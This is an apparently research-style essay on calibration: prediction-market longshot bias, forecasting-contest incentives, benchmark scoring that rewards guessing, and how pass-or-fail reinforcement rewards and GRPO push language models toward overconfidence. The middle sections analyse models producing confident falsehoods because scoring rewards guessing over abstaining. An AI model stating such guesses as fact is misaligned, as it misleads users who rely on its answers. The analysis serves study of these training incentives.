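Prediction markets might attract better-informed traders than racetracks, which draw people who enjoy gambling and keep a large share of the money bet. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) uses 313,972 prices from Kalshi, a federally licensed US exchange, for contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, but buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

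Losses this large can come from small errors in probability. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average. Traders on the other side pay 95 cents for a contract that wins 97% of the time, and earn about 2%. For the same reason, the average return across all contracts was −20% before fees and −22% after them, even though trading itself only moves money between traders.

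Losses on Kalshi depend partly on how people trade. After fees, "takers", who accept posted offers, lost 31% per contract on average, while "makers", who post offers and wait, lost 12%. Bürgi and colleagues can roughly reproduce this pattern by assuming that makers want a 4% return and overrate their own chances by half a percentage point. They can't tell whether takers misjudge small probabilities or like long odds, because the data don't identify individual traders.

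The markets' prices became more accurate each day as closing approached and improved sharply on the last day. The bias remained at closing, but it was weaker in the 2025 data and may be fading over the years. Earlier evidence, which Bürgi and colleagues review, is more favourable to markets. Researchers found no such bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange with no fees. On another exchange, InTrade, the bias appeared in contracts with a long time left to run but not in those about to close, possibly because traders wanted compensation for tying up their money.

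Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked at topic and timing together, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and a rival exchange, Polymarket. For each topic and time before resolution, Le estimated a *calibration slope*, the number by which one must multiply the log-odds of a price to match how often events happened. A slope of 1 means that prices are right on this measure. Above 1 they are too close to 50%, and below 1 they are too extreme. These are the results for Kalshi:

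| Topic | Last hour | 24–48 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A political contract priced at 70 cents a few days before resolution has had about an 83% chance of paying out. Political prices stay too close to 50%, which is the favourite-longshot bias, in which favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. The exceptions are markets with calibration slopes below 1, where prices are too far from 50%. In the last hour, a 70-cent weather contract has had only about a 64% chance, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast. Sports prices were close to correct during the final two days.

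Le found good calibration on average in the last hour, but Bürgi and colleagues found a clear bias at closing. The results probably differ partly because the studies covered different prices. Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, while two thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' study were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

Le suggests that political prices stay near 50% because committed partisans on both sides place large bets that cancel out. This resembles Manski's model, in which traders stake the same amount whether their beliefs are strong or weak. Kalshi data support Le's explanation, since larger political trades showed a stronger bias toward 50%, with the slope rising from 1.19 for single contracts to 1.74 for trades of over 100 contracts. On Polymarket, political prices were also too close to 50%, but trade size made no clear difference. The bias in politics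 therefore seems well supported, but Le's explanation for it seems much less certain.

### How the count changes the result

The largest of these studies, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Its results depend heavily on how returns are averaged. Polymarket often groups several contracts under one event, such as one for each candidate in an election. The table gives average returns for the longshots, with 95% confidence intervals.

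| What gets equal weight | Longshots (under 10 cents) | Favourites (90 cents or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.3% (−47.0 to +8.3) | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% (−8.4 to −4.2) | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% (+1.3 to +6.9) | +0.39% |

Longshots lost money on average when returns were weighted by dollar or by contract, but made money when each event counted equally. Longshot returns were worse in events with many contracts and in those on which people spent the most. The loss per dollar is very uncertain, since its interval includes zero. The small gain on favourites is more robust and appears under all three weightings.

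Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the usual favourite-longshot bias among both favourites and longshots in cryptocurrency and politics, whether they weighted by contract or by dollar. They did not find it in sports. With each contract counted equally, sports favourites lost 0.23%, with an interval that excluded zero, and longshots gained 2.4%, with an interval that included zero. Weighted by dollars, neither figure was clearly different from zero. This is modest evidence of a reversed bias in sports. Because sports contracts pay out in exactly the same way as political ones, it is hard to treat the favourite-longshot bias as an automatic result of the contract.

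The study also gives some reason to doubt that a fixed group of reckless gamblers is responsible for the losses on longshots. The 10% of accounts that most habitually bought longshots made 27% of the next month's cheap purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. Buyers lost money on longshots at every level of experience and in markets without reported fees.

### When only the top score wins

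Forecasting contests have a different win-or-lose payoff. Entrants state probabilities and are ranked by a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and only the best receive a prize. Entrants still get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe, but doing so may not give them the best chance of winning a prize.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters, here called Ana and Ben, compete for a prize by predicting one event. Ana believes the chance is 0.8 and Ben believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, Ana has the better score only when the event doesn't happen, so she expects to win 20% of the time. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time, and her expected Brier penalty rises only from 0.16 to 0.18.

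The temptation to misreport is even greater when all entrants hold the same beliefs. In an example from the 2018 version of Witkowski and colleagues' paper, every entrant gives each event a probability of 0.9. If ten entrants all report honestly, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If one of them raises a single report to 0.95, that entrant beats the other nine whenever the event happens, which is 90% of the time.

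Adding questions makes exaggeration less likely to win, at least between two forecasters. Suppose each event has a 0.7 chance of happening, one forecaster always reports 0.7, and the other always reports 0.8. The exaggerator gains 0.05 on the honest forecaster each time an event happens and loses 0.15 each time it doesn't. The exaggerator finishes ahead 70% of the time with one question, 53% with five independent questions, and about 11% with a hundred.

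A large field gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because coming first among hundreds of entrants usually takes luck as well as accuracy, and a bold forecast scores better than a cautious one when it turns out to be right. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle, estimated each team's chances, modelled what competitors were likely to submit, and then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

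Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They showed that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They considered both honest and competing rivals, and showed how someone who receives the forecasts can correct for the exaggeration.

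Accuracy doesn't guarantee a prize. Suppose one entrant reports the exact chance of an event, 0.7, while another reports 1 and a third reports 0. One of the other two will get a perfect score whether or not the event happens, so the most accurate entrant cannot win.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if reports and outcomes alone determine a contest's winner, honesty cannot be the single best strategy for every belief. With one event and one rival whose report is fixed, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. She could hold infinitely many beliefs, so many different reports must be equally good.

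Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants, each one's chance of the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. Nothing Ana does affects the other entrants' scores, so she maximizes her chance by maximizing her own expected score, and honesty is again the best strategy. In the example with Ben, her chance is 50.5% if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95. The drawback is that the prize goes almost at random. When there are many independent events, the organizers can run one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most, and the best forecaster's chance then approaches certainty as the number of events grows.

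### What carries over to training

Training with a pass-or-fail reward closely resembles the all-in bet. Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize average reward, so, like risk-neutral trading, it doesn't favor a safe reward over a risky one with the same average. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model earns the most on average by giving the answer most likely to be right, whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.99. It can't show caution by staking less, as a trader could, so its answer shows at most which option it rated most likely.

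The lesson from forecasting contests applies less directly to pass-or-fail rewards. Ana gains by exaggerating because her stated probability affects her rank, but a pass-or-fail reward ignores stated confidence. The contest results are therefore not evidence that such a reward raises stated confidence. They would be relevant to a training method that scored stated confidence and then rewarded only the best response in each group.

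GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which resembles the step that keeps forecasters honest in the lottery. It also divides by the standard deviation, which is less safe if the reward depends on stated confidence. Witkowski and colleagues tried giving each of two forecasters a chance of winning equal to their share of the total score. If both believed an event had a 90% chance and one reported that, the other could raise their chance of winning from 50% to 50.9% by reporting 80%. The original score was proper, meaning that it rewarded honest reports, but dividing it by a total that varied with the outcome removed that property. The standard deviation in GRPO also varies with the outcomes, so a proof that the original reward encourages honesty may not hold after the division.

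Misperception and a taste for risk, by contrast, are traits of the bettors. The racetrack tests favour misperception as the main source of the bias there, and the differences between topics on Kalshi and Polymarket also suggest that the contract alone doesn't cause it. Rewarding a model with 1 or 0 doesn't by itself create either trait, but a model could learn people's misjudgements from its data, for instance if developers trained it to match market prices.

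People who buy longshots overrate those bets' chances, but the resulting prices are mostly too close to 50%, which would count as underconfidence in a forecaster. The favourite-longshot bias therefore doesn't support the worry that pass-or-fail training makes models overconfident.

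## When a wrong answer costs no more than silence

Under a pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such scoring helps explain why language models still produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. The article is mostly about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, but most benchmarks have the same payoff as pass-or-fail training.

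### Why a guess beats an abstention

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the first version of the paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses a random date, such as September 10. The guess will be right about one time in 365, earning an average of about 1/365 of a point. Answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is slightly better.

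In the general proof, Kalai and colleagues assume that there are finitely many plausible answers, that the grader accepts at least one of them, and that every abstention scores 0. The model assigns each answer a probability of being accepted. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, which beats abstaining, however little information the model has.

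The advantage of guessing varies, though. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, about 90 times as much as a blind guess at a birthday. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

Now let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns an average of

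p − L(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above

t = L/(1 + L)

which is the *confidence threshold*, the chance of being right above which answering pays better than abstaining. The table applies it to an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 | Abstain |
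| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 | Abstain |

The first row is the pass-or-fail reward. The second is the "net score" that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering then scores p on average, so it is again the better choice when p is above t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scheme into the one with negative marks. With t = 0.75, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. The conversion wouldn't change the advantages in GRPO, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group.

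Espinosa and Gardeazabal, in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, show that the two schemes are equivalent only for test-takers who care solely about their average score. In their field experiment, students behaved differently under the two schemes, and the evidence suggested that risk aversion was the reason.

Both schemes in effect set a fixed confidence threshold, t, so the model's choice shows only whether its confidence is above or below t. Some proposed training rewards average over many thresholds to avoid this limitation.

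### Benchmark scores and training rewards

Pass-or-fail scoring can encourage guessing in two ways. If a developer uses it as a training reward, each update makes successful guesses more likely. If a developer uses it only to compare finished models or training methods, the candidate that guesses more tends to score higher, and the developer may keep that one.

The *Nature* article is mainly about the second way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so even WildBench may favour guessing.

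Earlier statements of the argument put more of the blame on training. The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) said that "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing". In a talk of the same title, coauthor Vempala (2025) said that the training after pretraining penalizes "I don't know" as much as errors, but he also called the work "entirely theoretical". OpenAI's summary said that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

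The proof shows that a model that perfectly maximized a pass-or-fail reward would never abstain. It doesn't show that a real training run would produce such a model, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models to find out. The birthday question illustrates why training might not. If a model guesses 16 dates at random, it has only about a 4% chance of getting any of them right. The rest of the time, guesses and abstentions all earn 0, so the update does nothing to discourage abstention. I expect the pressure to guess to be much stronger on questions where guesses often succeed.

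### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that is missing from its training text. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about as high as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. That share estimates how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model may still memorize the facts that appear once and get them right. The result holds even if the training text is free of errors and contains many abstentions. It assumes that the responses to which the model assigns high probability are about as common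 in its output as in the training text. Pretraining encourages this, but later training can change it. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Pretraining can therefore explain where the errors come from, but not why later training doesn't remove them.

### Two models that differ in how often they guess

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible without attempting those it isn't confident about, but developers often report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, by giving them each question first on its own and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

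| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has the higher accuracy but makes almost four times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the ranking. In similar figures that OpenAI had published earlier, o4-mini had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate, while the newer model had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate.

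With the instruction, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining, not from knowing less. It also chose well when to abstain. When it was free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. The instruction led it to answer about 62% more of the test, and if its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of those extra answers were right.

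### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues call a question *open rubric* if the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. In the usual *closed-rubric* test, the model sees only the question. They expected open rubrics to give developers more reason to adopt methods that reduce hallucination, and tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models when the study ran in February 2026. (The documentation for the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

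The method was a consistency check. A model answers the question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know". In the open-rubric tests, the prompt offered partial credit of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for abstaining, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The table shows average scores without and with the check, on the scale where an abstention scores 0.

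| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy. The check lowers it for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The gap between the first two columns is the error rate, which the check cut for Gemini from about 28% of questions to about 9% while lowering accuracy by 10 points.

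With open rubrics, the check improved every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9. This supports open rubrics less than it appears to, because the check also improved scores in the closed test once errors carried a penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to favour it. At a penalty of 0, the open-rubric test used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gains there don't show that abstaining more can raise accuracy.

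At a penalty of 1, telling all four models about the penalty raised their scores, even without the check. Telling Claude to guess also raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, because it had been declining to answer about a third of the questions.

The models generally abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, with one exception among the cases that Kalai and colleagues plot, but they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that answered nothing would have beaten them. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models were certainly overconfident in choosing to answer, but we can't tell from the scores whether they misjudged their chances or judged them correctly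 and failed to apply the threshold.

### Exams that penalize wrong answers

Examiners have penalized wrong answers for decades. NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (2025), a teaching unit from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, explains the classic formula

score = R − W/(C − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices per question. The penalty is L = 1/(C − 1), which gives a threshold of 1/C. With four choices a wrong answer costs a third of a point and the threshold is 25%, exactly the chance of a blind guess. A student who can rule out even one option has a 33% chance and should answer.

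In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel point out that under such formulas, answering is never worse than omitting for a rational student who wants the highest expected score. Yet the instructions on these tests typically discourage guessing, and students who follow them can lose marks. Budescu and Bar-Hillel recommend counting only right answers, which discourages omissions and makes scores depend less on students' motives and their judgement of uncertainty.

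In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga later tested how penalties affect guessing, using practice questions from the SAT II history tests once used in US university admissions. Every participant answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, as the guessing argument predicts. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although Baldiga found no difference in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with equal knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

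Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, found that rewarding omissions had a similar effect in about 10,000 mathematics tests. An omission scored the same as an error on half the questions and earned a point on the other half. When omissions earned a point, female participants omitted more questions than male participants, which lowered their scores. The difference was larger among high-ability participants.

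The stakes were much higher in Chile, which removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski, in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020), found that the change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. The change also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among high performers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry.

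Not every study finds this harm. In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Funk and Perrone randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men on both sets of questions, and by more on those with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Penalties clearly change who answers, but their effect on who does well seems to depend on the exam and the students.

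*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* cites evidence that penalties also improve a test's reliability, meaning that a student's score depends less on luck.

### Objections and replies

The exam research suggests an objection to penalties in benchmarks: the score mixes knowledge with willingness to take risks. A developer who saw only that one model beat another at a penalty of 3 couldn't tell whether it knew more or abstained better. Kalai and colleagues propose testing each model at several penalties, including 0, which is a good reply to this objection. At 0 the prompt includes an instruction to guess, so the score is close to the count of right answers that Budescu and Bar-Hillel prefer. The higher penalties then show how well the model adjusts. Using several penalties also addresses the complaint that any one penalty is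 arbitrary, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does much less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

People rarely attach a penalty to their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation, and a good score on a test that states its penalties wouldn't reveal this. Tests with unstated penalties suited to each kind of question would be closer to real use, but someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

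Benchmark accuracy may also influence developers less than Kalai and colleagues suggest. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a small loss on one benchmark evidently doesn't block a release. Kalai and colleagues could answer that developers also use scores to make many smaller choices about data, architecture and algorithms, where a few points might be decisive. That seems plausible to me, but their evidence for it is indirect. They show that most benchmarks reward guessing and that one method of reducing errors lowers accuracy, and they infer that this discourages developers from using such methods.

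Another possible solution is to let models answer every question and report their confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks, already measures calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reply that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always reports 0% has the worst possible error. The first model would at least warn its users, but some people ignore such warnings and might be better off with no answer. Many useful replies, such as "I would guess 1912", also fall between an answer and an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues concede that scoring only right, wrong and abstain leaves these out.

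## How reinforcement updates concentrate probability on one answer

A pass-or-fail reward depends on a model's output probabilities, which determine how often it gives each answer, but not on its stated confidence. Training can therefore make the model's samples agree with one another far too often, even if the model never states a confidence.

### The best mix of two answers

Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart. The right answer is A on 60% of them and B on the other 40%. Let s be the share of samples in which the model answers A. If s is 0.6, agreement between samples is a good guide to accuracy, because the model answers A as often as A is right.

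The average pass-or-fail reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

The expected reward rises steadily with s, so the model gets the most reward by always answering A. It is then right 60% of the time, but because every sample is A, estimating its confidence by resampling gives 100%. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* criticizes the standard reinforcement learning objective for causing this kind of distribution collapse.

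Pretraining on the same questions would instead move s toward 0.6, because next-word prediction minimizes the log loss, which here averages −0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s).

| Share of A | Average reward (higher is better) | Average log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.85 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | Infinite |

If an update adjusts the log-odds of A, ln(s/(1 − s)), the slope of the average reward is 0.2s(1 − s). This is positive for every mix of the two answers, so training on the reward keeps shifting probability toward A. For the log loss, the negative slope is 0.6 − s, so training raises s when it is below 0.6, lowers it when it is above, and leaves it unchanged at 0.6.

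The example works only if the model cannot distinguish the questions. If it were trained repeatedly on one question whose answer was always A, both methods would push s towards 1, and that certainty would be justified.

### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to its starting point. The penalty is β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from a standard result about the best policy under this penalty:

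new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

With rewards of 1 and 0, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by exp(1/β). Suppose a model starts with a 25% chance of solving the remainder question, or odds of 1 to 3. If β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the chance becomes 71%. If β is 0.1, the chance becomes 99.99%.

The effect of a given β depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reaching 90% accuracy takes a β of 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%.

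For the uncertain question, A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4, so the odds of A rise by a factor of exp(0.2/β).

| β | Factor applied to the odds of A | Best share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | About 7 × 10⁸⁶ | Almost exactly 1 |

A larger penalty reduces the overconfidence, but no finite β keeps the share at 0.6. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as commonly used, and at that value the penalty has almost no effect on the optimum.

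Some developers now drop the penalty. Dymetman cites researchers who consider it too conservative for long reasoning, and Ma and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. Without the penalty, the best share of A is 1. A real run may end with a share well below 1, but only because the push towards A weakens as s approaches 1 or because training ends.

### When several outputs are correct

Ma and colleagues found that output probabilities rose during GRPO training, and they argue that pass-or-fail rewards make this rise unavoidable. Their first proposition is that, without a term that encourages variety, any policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on a single correct output.

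That is true only if exactly one output is correct. The remainder question has many correct outputs, since different derivations can all end in 1. A model that alternates between two of them earns a reward of 1 every time, and so does a model that always writes the same one. The proof uses the fact that a linear objective has an optimum at a corner, where one output has all the probability. But other points can be equally good, and according to the paper's appendix, any distribution over correct outputs satisfies the conditions for an optimum. Dymetman makes the same point about pass-or-fail rewards in general.

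How much this matters depends on how confidence is measured. If all the derivations end in the same answer, agreement is 100% regardless of the mix of derivations, but the output probability of each response can still be low.

Adding a KL penalty determines how the optimal policy divides probability among equally rewarded outputs, and it does not concentrate that probability on a single output. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two outputs with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model, whatever the penalty's weight β. If one derivation was three times as likely as another with the same reward before training, it is still three times as likely at the optimum.

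A collapse onto one derivation therefore needs another explanation, and the way models learn from samples may provide it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome. They find that the probabilities of any two outcomes change according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

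where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct outputs have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong one has 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct outputs have an advantage of 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, and the more common output pulls further ahead, even though the rewards are equal. The model produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often.

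Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable. With pass-or-fail rewards the growth is slower, because the advantage of every correct output shrinks as accuracy rises. Solving their equation for this example gives the following path:

| Model's accuracy | Ratio of the two correct outputs | Probability of the more common one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 3 | 0.30 |
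| 90% | 8 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 24 | 0.95 |
| 99.9% | 74 | 0.99 |

The model comes to favour one output heavily, but the ratio keeps growing only while the model still makes errors. The equation also assumes that the objective is expected reward alone. With a KL penalty added, the optimum has the original ratio of 3. Real language models share parameters among outputs, so their ratios could be higher or lower than the equation gives.

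Dymetman suggests that a model might collapse even with a penalty if it can't represent the ideal mixture. In a small test, the outputs were sequences of three symbols drawn from 0, 1 and 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched. The trained model could see only the previous symbol when it chose the next one, so it couldn't check the rule directly. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal mixture would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that contain two different symbols, which the model rarely produced. A model that could see both earlier symbols also collapsed when the penalty was weak, which suggests that limited capacity wasn't the only cause.

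Certainty about a correct answer isn't overconfidence, so Ma and colleagues also have to explain why a model becomes overconfident on other questions. They argue that its probabilities change smoothly from one question to the next, so certainty about a training question carries over to similar questions with different answers. This is plausible, but we can't infer from smoothness alone how far the certainty spreads, or whether it reaches questions that people ask. The example with A and B doesn't depend on this argument, because A is wrong 40% of the time during training.

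### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues' second proposition is that, in an overconfident model, the update that most improves accuracy works against the update that most improves calibration. Let R be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to each output. Let c be the average confidence and p the accuracy. If l(c, p) is the calibration loss, they find that

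alignment of the two updates = −(∂l/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if correct outputs tend to carry higher confidence. A negative alignment means that the two updates partly oppose each other. The intuition is that making correct outputs more common also makes high-confidence outputs more common, and this raises an average confidence that is already too high.

The proof assumes that the model is overconfident and that correct outputs have higher confidence on average than incorrect ones. It also treats each output's confidence as fixed. This is reasonable when confidence is a number written in the response, but not when it is the output's probability, which training changes directly. The exact formula also requires that the model can adjust the probability of each output separately.

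A less obvious assumption is that accuracy stays fixed when the calibration loss is differentiated. But the loss depends on p as well as c, and a gap between 90% confidence and 50% accuracy can close from either side. If the loss is the squared gap (c − p)², including the missing term gives

alignment = 2(c − p) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance of R, which is p(1 − p). The alignment is therefore never negative for an overconfident model.

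Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and its confidence is 0.95 on those and 0.85 on the incorrect ones. Ma and colleagues' formula gives an alignment of −0.02. Including the missing term changes this to +0.18, because improving accuracy also helps close the gap between confidence and accuracy.

The conflict can still arise in a method that treats current accuracy as a fixed target and corrects only the confidence. But a negative alignment means only that the directions of fastest improvement for accuracy and calibration partly oppose each other. Another update may improve both, such as one that lowers stated confidence and makes correct answers more common. The proposition is therefore weak evidence that a trade-off is unavoidable, and the case for training accuracy and confidence separately, as Ma and colleagues do, depends on their experiments.

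### Dividing by the standard deviation

With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula is about √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it multiplies a question's weight by about 2 when the success rate is 50%, 3.3 when it is 90% and 10 when it is 99%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions a model has almost mastered, and suggests that this may contribute to the loss of variety when a dataset contains many easy questions.

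In the example with A and B, the division strengthens the push towards A from 0.2s(1 − s) to 0.2√(s(1 − s)), without changing the direction of training. At a share of 0.99, the push is ten times as strong as without the division, so the model approaches complete agreement faster.

The division can do more harm when the reward depends on a stated probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict uncertain events. They used the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, as the reward.

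Their artificial test had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen probability of "yes". A minimal model learned to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. In a second test, Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, and laboratory results determined the reward. The researchers compared GRPO with three alternatives, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which differ in how they calculate the advantage.

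| Algorithm | Reward is compared with | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A learned estimate of the reward | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | The average of the other responses | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| GRPO without the division | The group average | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | The group average, then divided | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |

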